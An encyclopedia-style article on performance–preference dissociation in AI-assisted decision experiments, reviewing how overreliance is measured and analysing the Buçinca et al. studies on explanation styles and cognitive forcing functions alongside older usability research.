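# Performance–preference dissociation in AI-assisted decision experiments

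## Overreliance, user ratings and how experiments measure both

Performance–preference dissociation occurs in experiments on tools and displays when people do better with one design but rate another higher. It matters for AI decision aids, which recommend an answer but leave the final decision to a person, such as a loan officer or a doctor. A common worry is that people accept wrong advice from these aids. Some designs make that less likely, but in some experiments those designs get the lowest ratings for trust, preference or ease of use. In other experiments, they are rated about the same as the alternatives, or higher. Anyone who chooses a design by asking users which one they like is assuming that the design they prefer also leads to better decisions.

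### A typical experiment

Suppose a researcher recruits people through an online job site and shows each of them thirty loan applications, one at a time. For each application, the participant predicts whether the borrower will repay. An AI offers its own prediction, which the participant can follow or ignore. The researcher already knows whether each loan was repaid, so they can mark both the AI's and the participant's predictions as right or wrong.

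The interface varies between participants. Some see the AI's prediction and its explanation immediately (a simple explanation design). Others must first commit to their own answer, or wait half a minute for the advice. Such a step is called a cognitive forcing function because it makes people think before they can accept the AI's recommendation. At the end, everyone fills in a questionnaire about the system.

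Real studies follow this outline with many different tasks. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021) surveyed more than 100 papers, with tasks that included predicting re-arrests, diagnosing diseases, answering law school admission questions and choosing medicines for imaginary aliens. The alien tasks have the advantage that nobody brings prior knowledge to them, but their results may not carry over to a clinic. Researchers simulated the AI in seven of the 22 studies reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026). In 20 of the 22, the participants were lay people or online workers rather than specialists, and the average study had about 309 participants.

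Researchers usually control how often the AI is wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) set the advice to be right on exactly 75% of trials. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) gave each participant 30 problems, with an AI that was right on 71% of them in some settings and 64% in another. At 71%, a participant sees about nine pieces of wrong advice. That is too few to measure one person's overreliance well, which is one reason these studies need so many people.

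### What counts as relying too much

Overreliance means accepting the AI's advice when it is incorrect, and underreliance means rejecting the advice when it is correct. Appropriate reliance means accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice.

All three terms describe what people do, not how they feel about the system. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) stress this distinction in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* and trace the two opposite failures to a 1997 typology by Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley, who described the "misuse" and "disuse" of automation. Trust is an attitude that influences reliance but doesn't determine it. Someone can trust a system and still check its answers, or distrust it and accept them because a deadline is close.

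A participant who gives the same wrong answer as the AI might have given it without help. To tell whether participants relied on the AI, many researchers ask for an answer before the advice appears and let the participant revise it afterwards. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) excludes cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start and sorts the rest into four outcomes. A person who starts out right and gets wrong advice can keep their answer (correct self-reliance) or switch (overreliance). A person who starts out wrong and gets right advice can switch (correct AI reliance) or keep their answer (incorrect self-reliance).

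The measured rate of overreliance depends a good deal on the method used. Suppose a participant receives wrong advice on 20 yes-or-no questions. On 8 of them, the participant had already given the same wrong answer and kept it. On the other 12, the participant started out right and switched to the AI's answer 3 times. If every wrong answer that matches the AI's counts as overreliance, the rate is 11 out of 20, or 55%. If only switches count, as in *Adjust for Trust*, it is 3 out of 12, or 25%. Both figures describe the same behaviour, so it is unsafe to compare overreliance rates across studies without checking which definition each one used.

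Asking for a first answer also pushes people to engage with the problem instead of relying on the prediction, as Lai and colleagues point out. This makes the procedure a cognitive forcing function, which may lower the overreliance it is meant to measure. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 studies had people decide first and four showed the advice from the beginning, with some papers using both procedures.

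### From two kinds of case to one total

A single accuracy figure mixes the cases where the AI was right with the cases where it was wrong. If e is the AI's error rate, then

overall accuracy = (1 − e) × accuracy when the AI is right + e × accuracy when the AI is wrong.

With yes-or-no decisions, the first accuracy is 100% minus the rate of underreliance and the second is 100% minus the rate of overreliance, counting all cases. (With more than two options a person can reject wrong advice and still pick a different wrong answer, so the second equality no longer holds.)

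Here is an invented example with 100 yes-or-no cases and an AI that is right on 80 of them.

| | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Right decisions in the 80 cases where the AI is right | 76 (95%) | 72 (90%) |
| Right decisions in the 20 cases where the AI is wrong | 4 (20%) | 10 (50%) |
| Right decisions in all 100 cases | 80 | 82 |

Design B cuts overreliance from 80% to 50% but raises total accuracy by only two points. The gain is small partly because the AI's advice is wrong in just a fifth of the cases, and partly because people who have learned to doubt the AI also reject some good advice, which turns four right decisions into wrong ones. People using design A do exactly as well as the AI would have done alone.

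Which design gives higher overall accuracy depends on the AI's error rate, e. Moving from A to B lowers accuracy by 5 percentage points where the AI is right and raises it by 30 where the AI is wrong, so the net change is 30e − 5(1 − e), or 35e − 5, which is zero when e is one seventh, about 14%. With an AI that is wrong on 10% of cases, design A would have the higher overall accuracy, 87.5% to 86%, even though its users accept four out of five wrong recommendations. This assumes that people behave the same way whatever the error rate, which they may well not. So "people decide better with this design" can mean less overreliance or higher overall accuracy, and one can be true without the other.

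On the raw figures, people in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* got better results by following the AI more, with no sign that they had become better at spotting its mistakes. Between the first and fourth conditions, the share of all trials on which people followed right advice rose from 50.8% to 58.0%. The share on which they overrode wrong advice fell from 10.9% to 8.9%, a drop that was not statistically significant. Appropriate reliance, the sum of the two, rose from 61.7% to 66.9%. When people did override the AI, they were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one.

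How often people agree with the AI is even less informative by itself. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) describes a case where the AI is right two thirds of the time and people follow it two thirds of the time. Their accuracy is 100% if they override only wrong advice, but 33.3% if they override only right advice. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) sensibly concludes that researchers should score responses to right and wrong AI outputs separately, rather than rely only on overall accuracy or users' opinions of the system.

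### How researchers collect the ratings

Some questionnaire items concern the work, such as how mentally demanding or difficult it was and how confident the participant felt in the decisions. Others concern the system, such as whether the participant trusts it, finds it helpful or complex, likes it, or would want to use it again. Lai and colleagues list dozens of such measures and complain that many papers do not make the actual questions available, which makes it hard to know whether "trust" means the same thing in different studies. Reported trust also may not track behaviour, since people can report high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them, as Raees and Papangelis note.

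Most items are statements or questions with a numbered scale. On a five-point scale, 1 might stand for "strongly disagree" and 5 for "strongly agree". Researchers average the answers across people, often after combining two or three related items. Seven-point scales are also common, and a 4 is a good score on a five-point scale but only the midpoint on a seven-point one.

In a between-subject design, each participant uses one interface, and researchers compare group averages. In a within-subject design, each participant uses every interface and can say which they prefer, but practice or tiredness may affect their responses to later ones, so researchers vary the order. If the interface that leads to better decisions gets lower ratings in a between-subject study, no participant has actually chosen the worse interface over the better one, because each rated only the one they used.

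Researchers call a difference between designs statistically significant when a difference at least that large would seldom arise by chance if the designs were equivalent. The usual threshold is a probability below 5%, written p < 0.05. A significant difference can still be tiny, and a non-significant one does not prove that the designs are equal, especially in a small study.

Some questionnaires also measure need for cognition, or how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. John Cacioppo and Richard Petty developed the idea in the early 1980s. People answer questions such as whether they would rather face a complex problem than a simple one. Ibrahim and colleagues list a low need for cognition among the traits that make overreliance more likely, citing a 2021 experiment on cognitive forcing.

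Much of this rests on a distinction between fast thinking, which is habitual and nearly effortless, and analytical thinking, which is slow and deliberate. A person who glances at a recommendation, finds it plausible and clicks "accept" is thinking fast. Cognitive forcing functions are meant to prompt analytical thinking, which takes effort, so people might well dislike an interface that requires it.

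### Where the idea came from

The idea that people may not like what helps them is older than AI advice and comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines and displays. In *Performance vs. Preference* (1993), Robert Bailey reviewed several studies in which the two had diverged and argued for treating them separately. Anthony Andre and Christopher Wickens published an article on the same problem, *When Users Want What's not Best for Them* (1995).

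In *The Effect of Computer Experience on Subjective and Objective Software Usability Measures*, Kissel (1995) had 12 volunteers look up customers' account numbers by typing a command, by clicking through a two-level menu and by scrolling through a list. Five of them (about 42%) rated the list best, but the menu was the fastest. Everyone rated the command line worst, and it was also the slowest. With so few participants, this is more an illustration than a finding, but all of them recognised the worst design, and their ratings differed from the timings only in the choice between the other two.

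Jakob Nielsen and Jonathan Levy reviewed 57 studies in 1994 and found that in about three quarters of them, users preferred the design with which they performed best. However, they worked from published summaries and could record little more than which design came out ahead on each measure. Hornbæk and Law obtained the raw data of 73 studies from researchers for *Meta-Analysis of Correlations Among Usability Measures* (2007). In the 39 studies that measured both effectiveness (mostly error rates and task completion) and satisfaction, the two had a correlation of 0.164, on a scale where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Squaring the correlation shows that each measure accounted for less than 3% of the variation in the other.

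That link is weak but runs in the expected direction, and 86% of the studies showed a positive correlation. In the studies that recorded both errors and preferences, error rates were about 13% on the interfaces people preferred and 18% on the others. So with ordinary software, people do not usually prefer the interface they perform worse on. The same data give less reason to trust people's judgements of their own accuracy. In the six studies that asked for them, these judgements had an average correlation of 0.22 with actual accuracy, and the correlations, which ranged from −0.23 to 0.80, were too scattered to distinguish from no relation.

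Sauro and Lewis (2009), in *Correlations among Prototypical Usability Metrics*, suspected that this picture was too pessimistic for the tests companies actually run. They gathered data from 90 usability tests, most of them in a laboratory, with well-defined tasks such as filing an expense report. Satisfaction ratings given right after each task correlated at 0.51 with task completion, compared with 0.24 for ratings given once at the end of the test. *The Difference of Preference versus Performance Can Differ* (Raghavan and Perlman, 2000) had also found that the timing of the question mattered, in a hypertext experiment. The two reviews conflict less than they seem to, because Hornbæk and Law covered a much wider range of tasks and measures, and most of the studies they reviewed asked for ratings only once or twice per participant.

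A correlation of 0.51 still allows many people to be satisfied with a bad result. Sauro's *Do Users Fail A Task And Still Rate It As Easy?*, which uses the same database, found that 14% of users who failed a task gave it the highest possible satisfaction score. Many of those tasks were routine office jobs, where failure is presumably easier to notice than a wrong recommendation that sounds right.

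## Two kinds of explanation for judging the fat in a meal (2020)

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, gave people an AI aid that explained its advice in two ways. People preferred one kind of explanation but caught more of the AI's mistakes with the other.

The task was to judge from a photograph whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients in a plate of food. The researchers wanted to check two shortcuts common in research on AI explanations. One was to ask people to predict what the AI would say, instead of having them make decisions with its help. The other was to use people's ratings of how much they trusted or liked the AI as a sign of how well they would do. In two online experiments, 183 people predicted the AI's answers and another 102 made their own decisions. The researchers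 also watched 11 people make the same decisions in person while thinking aloud.

### Example plates and ingredient lists

An inductive explanation showed four photographs of other plates the AI had classed as similar. In the decision experiment, the caption added that these plates did or did not reach the fat threshold. The user had to work out what the plates had in common and whether the new one belonged with them. A deductive explanation listed the ingredients the AI had recognised as the plate's main nutrients. The user could then apply general knowledge, such as that bacon is fatty, to the plate.

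Either kind of explanation could reveal a mistake by the AI. In one case, the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, which a user could notice by comparing the photographs. In another, the AI's list included avocados and bacon, although the plate held apples and beets.

Each person judged 24 plates, and the researchers scripted the AI's answers so that it was right on 75% of them. Its six errors always came at the same positions in the sequence. People who received explanations saw one kind for the first 12 plates and the other kind for the last 12, in an order that varied between people, so each of them saw three wrong recommendations with each kind.

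### Ratings and accuracy in the decision experiment

The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online job site. Of the 102 people in the analysis, 18 had no AI, 19 saw recommendations without explanations, and 65 saw recommendations with both kinds of explanation. These are the results for the 65:

| | Inductive (example plates) | Deductive (ingredient list) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
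| Trust in the AI, out of 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 | 0.01 |
| Helpfulness, out of 5 | 3.65 | 3.92 | 0.06 |
| Share who preferred this AI | 37% | 63% | 0.05 |
| Right decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% | not significant |
| Right decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% | 0.01 |

The questions had only two possible answers, so anyone who answered wrongly after a wrong recommendation had accepted it. People accepted 52% of the wrong recommendations with deductive explanations and 37% with inductive ones. The same people used both kinds, so differences between groups of participants cannot explain the result. However, people did not give an answer before seeing the advice, so they may have made some of these mistakes without it.

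There may have been many such mistakes, since people without the AI were right only 46% of the time, slightly below chance. The researchers randomly varied which foods the AI got wrong, so unaided people would presumably have done about as badly on those plates as on the rest. By that rough comparison, people who got wrong advice with an ingredient list did about as well as they would have without the AI, and people who got wrong advice with example plates did better. This is possible because noticing that the AI has misread the plate is a strong hint about the right answer to a yes-or-no question. However, the group without the AI was small, and the researchers did not test this comparison.

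The preference result is borderline. The 63% share is 41 of 65 people, and if one of them had chosen differently, the p-value would have risen to about 0.08. But 65% of people said they trusted the AI with deductive explanations more when asked to choose directly, and 68% found it more helpful, both statistically significant results. People reported understanding the AI's recommendations about equally well with either kind of explanation.

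Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two kinds of explanation. Weighting the figures in the table by the AI's 75% accuracy gives about 74% for inductive explanations and 73% for deductive ones. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) therefore slightly overstates this finding when it cites it as evidence that users can prefer and trust an interface that leads to worse task performance. The dissociation is between users' ratings and their overreliance on the AI.

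Ratings and accuracy agreed when the comparison was between having explanations and having none. People who saw explanations of either kind trusted the AI more than people who saw only recommendations (3.56 against 3.17) and found it more helpful (3.78 against 3.26). They also made more correct decisions (74% against 68%). In this experiment, a designer relying on ratings would have chosen well about whether to include explanations, but would have been misled about which kind helped people catch errors.

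The researchers repeated both online experiments with almost the same set-up and report that the main results were again statistically significant. They mention this in one sentence and give no figures, so readers cannot tell whether the differences were as large the second time. The repeat experiments still make it less likely that the original results were due to chance.

### The preference reversed when people predicted the AI's answers

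In the prediction experiment, people saw the same kinds of explanation, were also told the plate's true fat content, and had to predict what the AI would decide. This time they favoured inductive explanations. They rated their trust in the AI at 3.55 with inductive explanations and 3.40 with deductive ones, and 62% said they would rather use the AI with inductive explanations to assess real meals. These differences were statistically significant.

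People predicted the AI's answer correctly 64% of the time with both inductive and deductive explanations. When the explanation contained errors, they were right 40% of the time with inductive explanations and 41% with deductive ones. Someone who ignored the explanations and predicted that the AI would always be right should have scored about 75% overall.

A company that had run only this experiment would have chosen inductive explanations because people liked them, although the people who actually made decisions with the aid preferred the other kind. Inductive explanations are also better for catching wrong advice, but the company would have seen no sign of that difference in this experiment.

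Researchers still use prediction tasks, and have a reasonable case for doing so when they want to measure whether people understand an AI. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to predict a simulated AI's classifications of line graphs from highlighted regions. They varied how accurately the highlights matched the part of the graph that determined the answer, from 100% down to 55%. People's ratings were related to how well they predicted the AI only when the highlights were fully accurate. Outside an experiment, users usually cannot check how accurate an explanation is, so they cannot tell whether to rely on their impression of it. Some people also predicted the AI well but described the wrong pattern when asked what it was using, so good predictions are an imperfect sign of understanding.

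### Eleven people thinking aloud

For the in-person study, Buçinca and colleagues recruited 11 people aged 23 to 29, mostly graduate students, to do the decision task. Eight preferred inductive explanations, nine said they trusted them more, and ten found them easier to understand. This was unexpected because the online participants had preferred deductive explanations when doing the decision task.

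The researchers suspect that thinking aloud caused the change. People who have to talk through a decision pay more attention to the explanation, as people in the prediction task must. Thinking aloud would then itself be a cognitive forcing function. That would be a problem for designers, who often ask people to think aloud to find out how they normally work with a product.

The study cannot confirm this suspicion, though it is a sensible one. The 11 people differed from the online workers in education and probably in motivation, and they had an interviewer in the room. The group was also very small. If people were equally likely to prefer either kind, a split at least as uneven as 8 to 3 would happen about 23% of the time. A proper test would assign people from the same pool to think aloud or work silently.

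One of the 11 participants often judged the plate first and then used the example plates and the recommendation as confirmation. With ingredient lists, people tended to go through the AI's explanation and recommendation before deciding, which might help explain why online participants accepted more wrong advice with the lists. Many of the 11 said that errors were easier to spot with inductive explanations, yet they agreed with wrong recommendations more often when they saw those explanations, the opposite of the online result.

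### Does mental effort explain the results?

The researchers attribute the results to people avoiding mental effort when they can. People can't do the prediction task properly without studying the explanations, so they noticed how demanding each kind was and preferred the easier one. In the decision task, they could accept the AI's recommendation without studying the explanation, and the researchers suspect they did so because they found the ingredient lists too demanding to check. The researchers add that an explanation that seems to require more thought may make the AI look more competent.

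Only the prediction task included numerical ratings of effort. Participants rated deductive explanations as more demanding (2.94 against 2.79 out of 5), and 61% said these explanations required more thinking. In the think-aloud study, which used the decision task, several people also said the ingredient lists made them think more and take longer to decide. If dislike of effort were enough to explain the ratings, deductive explanations should have done worse in all three studies, but they did better among the online workers who made their own decisions.

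This account therefore works only if people avoided the effort by not examining the lists. That could be true, but the researchers report no measure of mental demand or of attention to the explanations for those workers. Someone who ignored both kinds of explanation would also have no obvious reason to prefer one. The preference would have to come from the lists making the AI look competent, which the researchers did not test. People also rejected almost half of the wrong recommendations when they saw ingredient lists, so they did not accept everything.

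A simpler possibility is that the online workers did not find the ingredient lists demanding. A short list is quick to read, and these workers did not have to talk through their decisions or predict what the AI would say.

In a later dissertation, *Worker-Centric AI for Decision Support* (2025), Buçinca argues more broadly that ready-made answers and explanations encourage fast thinking, and that people need to engage with advice to judge it well. This helps to explain overreliance in general but does not establish why people liked the ingredient lists. The simple explanation design in the 2021 follow-up by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, *To Trust or to Think*, also included a list of recognised ingredients.

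Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, give reasons to consider factors other than effort. They asked 26 people, most of them experienced with machine learning, to think aloud while judging either whether someone earned more than $50,000 or what profession an online biography described. Each person used two kinds of explanation. Feature-based explanations showed how strongly each fact or word had pushed the AI towards its answer. Example-based explanations showed two similar cases, with the AI's prediction and the true answer for each.

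With examples, people were right about 71% of the time in both tasks, compared with 61% on incomes and 64% on biographies with feature-based explanations. The difference was largest for biographies that people had classified correctly on their own but the AI got wrong. They gave the right answer again in 75% of those cases with examples and only 41% with feature-based explanations. These people were talking through their decisions and presumably thinking fairly hard, so lack of effort probably doesn't fully explain their overreliance.

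Chen and colleagues think that the content of the explanations mattered, because examples let people form their own view of the case first, and because two similar cases that the AI had got wrong were a clear warning. The photographs in the fat experiment didn't show the AI's past mistakes, so only the first reason could apply there.

In the 2023 study, 11 people preferred feature-based explanations, 10 preferred examples and 5 were undecided. But 7 of the 11 who preferred feature-based explanations had done better with examples. The 2020 paper does not report how each person's preference compared with their performance, so it is unclear how many of the 41 people who preferred deductive explanations had done worse with them.

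### Example-based explanations do not always reduce overreliance

The 2020 experiments used one everyday task, a simulated AI and online workers with little at stake. Later experiments disagree about whether examples help people reject wrong advice. In *Effects of AI and Logic-Style Explanations on Users' Decisions*, Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues (2023) found that examples instead led to overreliance, with both images and text. These inductive explanations were the most persuasive kind they tested, even when the AI was wrong.

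Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, had 274 people identify birds from photographs, first alone and then with an AI that was right on 7 of 12 images. After seeing wrong advice, people gave up a right answer an average of 11% of the time with no explanation, 16% with feature-based explanations, 21% with examples and 27% with both kinds together. The two groups that saw examples did significantly worse than the group with no explanation, but not significantly worse than the group with only feature-based explanations.

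In a second part, the same people predicted the AI's answer from the explanation. When the AI was wrong and the explanation was high-quality, people who saw examples were about 34 percentage points more accurate than people who saw feature-based explanations. Yet in the first part, examples had not made people any better at rejecting the AI's wrong answers. The researchers suggest that good examples can make a wrong answer more convincing. If the AI misidentifies a bird and then shows two photographs of the wrong species that look very similar to it, the resemblance seems to support the mistake.

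## Making people think before they accept an ingredient swap (2021)

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues varied what people had to do before they could see an AI's explanation. They mostly kept the explanation itself the same, whereas the experiments with example plates and ingredient lists varied its content. The added steps helped people reject wrong advice, but the evidence that people disliked them is weaker than the abstract suggests. According to the abstract, people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most, and later papers often cite the experiment for this trade-off.

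### Forcing functions in medicine

Cognitive forcing comes from research on diagnostic mistakes. Pat Croskerry's *Cognitive forcing strategies in clinical decisionmaking* (2003) proposed that emergency doctors learn to watch their own thinking and apply deliberate checks, some universal and others meant for a specific clinical pitfall.

Medicine also uses forcing functions, some of which work without anyone having to think. *Cognitive debiasing 2* (Croskerry, Singhal and Mamede, 2013) describes both strict and loose ones. At the strict end, a hospital removes concentrated potassium solutions from its wards, so nobody there can give one by mistake. At the loose end, a doctor follows a personal rule, such as ruling out the worst possible diagnosis first, which works only if the doctor remembers it. An AI interface can strictly control the timing of advice, for example by withholding it for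 30 seconds, but it can't make anyone use that time to think.

The medical evidence is mixed. Croskerry and colleagues cite a surgical checklist that reduced deaths and complications in several hospitals, and another checklist that reduced catheter infections. They list no published examples for several other forcing functions, including the worst-case rule. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes one study in which a checklist improved medical students' diagnoses and another in which training in cognitive forcing did not reduce their errors.

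One medical trial found something like the opposite of the trade-off in the AI experiment. O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, gave doctors and medical students ten cases designed to mislead them. After each case, half the participants had to complete an on-screen checklist that prompted them to ask whether they were sure, what was missing, whether the opposite could be true and what the worst case would be. The checklist group solved an average of 2.8 cases and the other group 3.1, a difference that was not statistically significant. In separate interviews, doctors and students received the checklist well and felt it made them more thoughtful.

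The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit. The researchers wanted about 168 participants but ended up with 76, because most recruits dropped out or gave unusable answers. The checklist group took only slightly longer than the other group, about 25 minutes against 23, and the researchers wonder whether people simply clicked through the checklist.

### The task and the six designs

Buçinca and colleagues showed people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in each meal with a low-carbohydrate one that had a similar flavour. Participants chose each ingredient from a list of about ten, so someone guessing would pick the right ingredient to remove about 10% of the time and get the whole swap right about 1% of the time.

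The six designs differed in whether and how people received advice:

| Design | What happened | Type |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | People saw only the photograph and the two lists | Baseline |
| Explanation | Advice and explanation appeared immediately | Simple explanation |
| Uncertainty | As above, plus the AI's confidence when it was unsure | Simple explanation |
| On demand | Advice and explanation appeared only if people clicked a button | Cognitive forcing |
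| Update | People decided first, then saw the advice and could change their answer | Cognitive forcing |
| Wait | Advice and explanation appeared after 30 seconds | Cognitive forcing |

The researchers had a different reason for expecting each forcing step to work. People who ask for advice might pay more attention to it, and unsolicited advice sometimes provokes resistance. People who have already decided might want to know why the AI disagrees. People who have to wait might form their own idea of the answer and then check whether the explanation supports it.

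The explanation listed the ingredients that the AI had recognised and suggested four substitutes for the one highest in carbohydrates. It also showed how much each substitute would reduce the carbohydrates and how similar it would taste. Flavour similarity, F, was the number of flavour molecules that the two ingredients shared, divided by the number found in either. The researchers combined it with the carbohydrate reduction, C, in a harmonic mean:

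score = 2FC / (F + C).

This formula favours substitutes that do reasonably well on both counts. A substitute with 50% similarity and a 50% reduction scores 50%, while one with 20% similarity and an 80% reduction scores only 32%.

The simulated AI was right 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it had failed to recognise the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and suggested replacing the second highest, which was never high in carbohydrates. For example, if a plate held rice, chicken and broccoli, the AI might miss the rice and suggest replacing the broccoli. Anyone who compared the AI's list with the photograph could notice that the rice was missing.

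Participants were Amazon Mechanical Turk workers who earned $2.50 for about 15 minutes' work. The best performer in each of three batches received another $3. Each person answered two blocks of 13 questions, with a different design in each block, and filled in a questionnaire after each block. The first question in each block was for practice, and three of the other 12 came with wrong advice.

The researchers recruited 260 people and excluded 49 who kept choosing ingredients that were not on the plate. Another 12 had used only designs the paper does not report, which left 199. Judging by the number of decisions in the analysis, about 44 people used each of the five designs with an AI.

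### Forcing helped when the AI was wrong, but not overall

| | No AI | Simple explanations | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient removed, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Right ingredient removed, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Whole swap right, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| Whole swap right, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |

The "AI wrong" figures for people without the AI come from the same questions, answered without the bad advice. Nearly half of these people found the right ingredient, compared with only 8% of those given simple explanations, which is slightly below chance. This is clearer evidence of harm from wrong advice than the 2020 experiment provided, because unaided people in that experiment did no better than chance. Cognitive forcing recovered 19 of the 41 percentage points lost. All the differences between the three groups on these questions were statistically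 significant.

When the AI's advice was wrong, people with simple explanations accepted its choice of ingredient 64% of the time and made another mistake 27% of the time. With cognitive forcing, they accepted it 48% of the time and made another mistake 26% of the time. So the forcing steps reduced overreliance on this choice without increasing other mistakes. For the whole swap, overreliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which was not significant.

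The choice of ingredient is probably the better measure, because to get the whole swap right, people also had to pick the single best substitute by the researchers' formula. A sensible second-best substitute counted as wrong. Even without bad advice, people got the whole swap right on only 18% of these questions.

The researchers had also predicted that cognitive forcing would improve performance across all questions, but it did not. People got the whole swap right 33% of the time with forcing and 35% with simple explanations. Neither this difference nor the one-point difference in choosing the ingredient was significant.

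A likely reason is that people also rejected more good advice. Since a quarter of the advice was wrong, the figures in the table imply that when the AI was right, people removed the right ingredient about 72% of the time with simple explanations and about 67% with cognitive forcing. That 5-point loss on three quarters of the questions nearly cancels the 19-point gain on the quarter where the AI was wrong. These are rough estimates, because the published percentages are rounded and statistically adjusted. Someone who accepted every suggestion would have been right 75% of the time, better than the average for any group.

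The three forcing designs did not differ significantly in performance or ratings, and neither did the two simple ones. With about 44 people per design, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. Designers therefore can't use it to choose between making people wait and making them decide first, and it gives no good evidence that stricter steps work better or annoy people more.

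Jessica (2022), in *when are cognitive forcing functions interesting*, a post on a statistics blog, suggests using the effect of simply making people stop and think as a baseline for judging more elaborate designs. If a new kind of explanation does no better than a pause, the explanation may not be what helped. Jessica also warns against stories of a small nudge with a big effect, partly because people have different reasons for being thoughtless and may react differently to the same nudge.

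### Only perceived complexity differed significantly

After each block, people rated their agreement with four statements on a five-point scale:

| Statement | No AI | Simple explanations | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I trust this AI's suggestions for optimal replacement" | – | 3.91 | 3.72 |
| "I would like to use this system frequently" | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| "I found this task difficult" | 3.66 | 2.86 | 2.84 |
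| "The system was complex" | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

Trust and preference were slightly lower with cognitive forcing, but neither difference was significant. The trust result corresponds to a p-value of about 0.09, so a real difference in trust is quite possible, but it would probably be small because the observed gap is less than a fifth of a point.

People found the forcing designs significantly more complex than the simple ones but rated the task equally difficult with both. This fits poorly with the idea that people dislike forcing because it makes them work harder. They might have noticed the extra step without finding the decisions more demanding.

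People were significantly more willing to use both kinds of design than to work without an AI, and they found the task significantly easier with them. But when the AI was wrong, people did best without it. The comparison between having an AI and not having one therefore shows this experiment's clearest mismatch between ratings and error-catching. Even there, the ratings matched overall performance, because people made better decisions with the AI across all the questions.

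### What the correlations can show

The researchers predicted that people who rated a design more favourably would do worse when the AI was wrong, and the results supported this. Higher trust and higher preference both correlated with worse performance on those questions, for the choice of ingredient as well as the whole swap. People who trusted the AI more also accepted more of its wrong ingredient choices. People who found the task more difficult were better at choosing the right ingredient when the AI was wrong.

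These results were statistically significant, but they do not show that people like a design less when it makes them catch more errors. Some people may be more trusting than others, whichever design they use. Suppose that half of all users rate their trust at 4.5 and catch 10% of the AI's errors with any design, while the other half rate it at 3 and catch 40%. Every design then has the same average trust rating (3.75) and the same average catch rate (25%), but across all users, higher trust still goes with worse performance.

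Cause and effect could also run the other way, because people rated the AI after using it. Someone who noticed that it had missed the rice would probably trust it less, so a forcing step might lower trust by helping people see the AI's mistakes. Slightly lower trust in an AI that is wrong a quarter of the time might mean the design is working, and has little to do with whether people find the design unpleasant.

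People who gave higher preference ratings also did worse at choosing the ingredient when the AI was right. This correlation looks more like a difference between people than between designs. If they had followed the system too readily because they liked it, they should have done well on those questions. A simpler explanation is that some people were less careful throughout and also tended to agree with positive statements, but the researchers did not test this.

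The no-AI group gave the lowest preference ratings and the highest difficulty ratings, and did best on the questions where the AI was wrong. The paper's text does not specify whether the correlations for preference and difficulty include this group. If they do, some of the apparent trade-off comes from comparing people who had an AI with people who did not.

The comparison of group averages is the better test of whether forcing lowers ratings, because the researchers assigned the designs at random. Each person tried two designs, so for people who used one simple design and one forcing design, the researchers could also have checked whether the design that helped a person catch more errors was the one that person rated lower. The analysis of averages accounted for repeated answers from the same person, but the researchers describe the correlations as ordinary Pearson correlations, which do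 not.

### People who enjoy thinking liked forcing less

Buçinca and colleagues worried that cognitive forcing might mostly help people who were already doing well. After the first block, participants answered four questions about their need for cognition, and the researchers split them at the median score. The high scorers got the whole swap right 44% of the time, compared with 23% for the low scorers.

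An asterisk marks a significant difference between forcing and simple explanations within a group:

| | High scorers: simple | High scorers: forcing | Low scorers: simple | Low scorers: forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, AI wrong | 8% | 29%* | 9% | 26%* |
| Whole swap right, AI wrong | 2% | 11%* | 3% | 6% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | 77% | 57%* | 50% | 37% |
| Trust | 3.89 | 3.56* | 3.93 | 3.93 |
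| Preference | 3.75 | 3.44* | 3.73 | 3.86 |
| Complexity | 2.64 | 2.95* | 2.96 | 3.11 |

The high scorers' results are the best evidence in this experiment for a performance–preference dissociation. With cognitive forcing, they rejected more wrong advice but trusted the AI less and were less willing to use the system. Low scorers' ratings did not differ significantly between the two kinds of design, though their average preference was slightly higher with forcing.

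If people dislike forcing because it takes effort, it is odd that the people who enjoy effortful thinking were the ones who rated it lower. The experiment does not settle why they did. Perhaps they were already thinking about the problem and found the extra step a nuisance, but that doesn't fit their decisions very well, because with simple explanations they accepted 77% of the AI's wrong choices of ingredient. They may instead have lost some trust in the AI because forcing helped them notice its errors, but low scorers improved almost as much at finding the right ingredient and reported no loss of trust.

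The performance figures only partly support the claim that high scorers benefited more. High scorers gained 9 points on the whole swap, and low scorers gained 3. For the choice of ingredient, the gains were 21 and 17 points, both significant. A significant gain in one group and a non-significant gain in the other does not establish that the gains differ. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a p-value of about 0.15 for the difference in gains on the whole swap. The same calculation for preference gives about 0.05, so the evidence that the two groups felt differently about forcing is somewhat stronger, but still borderline.

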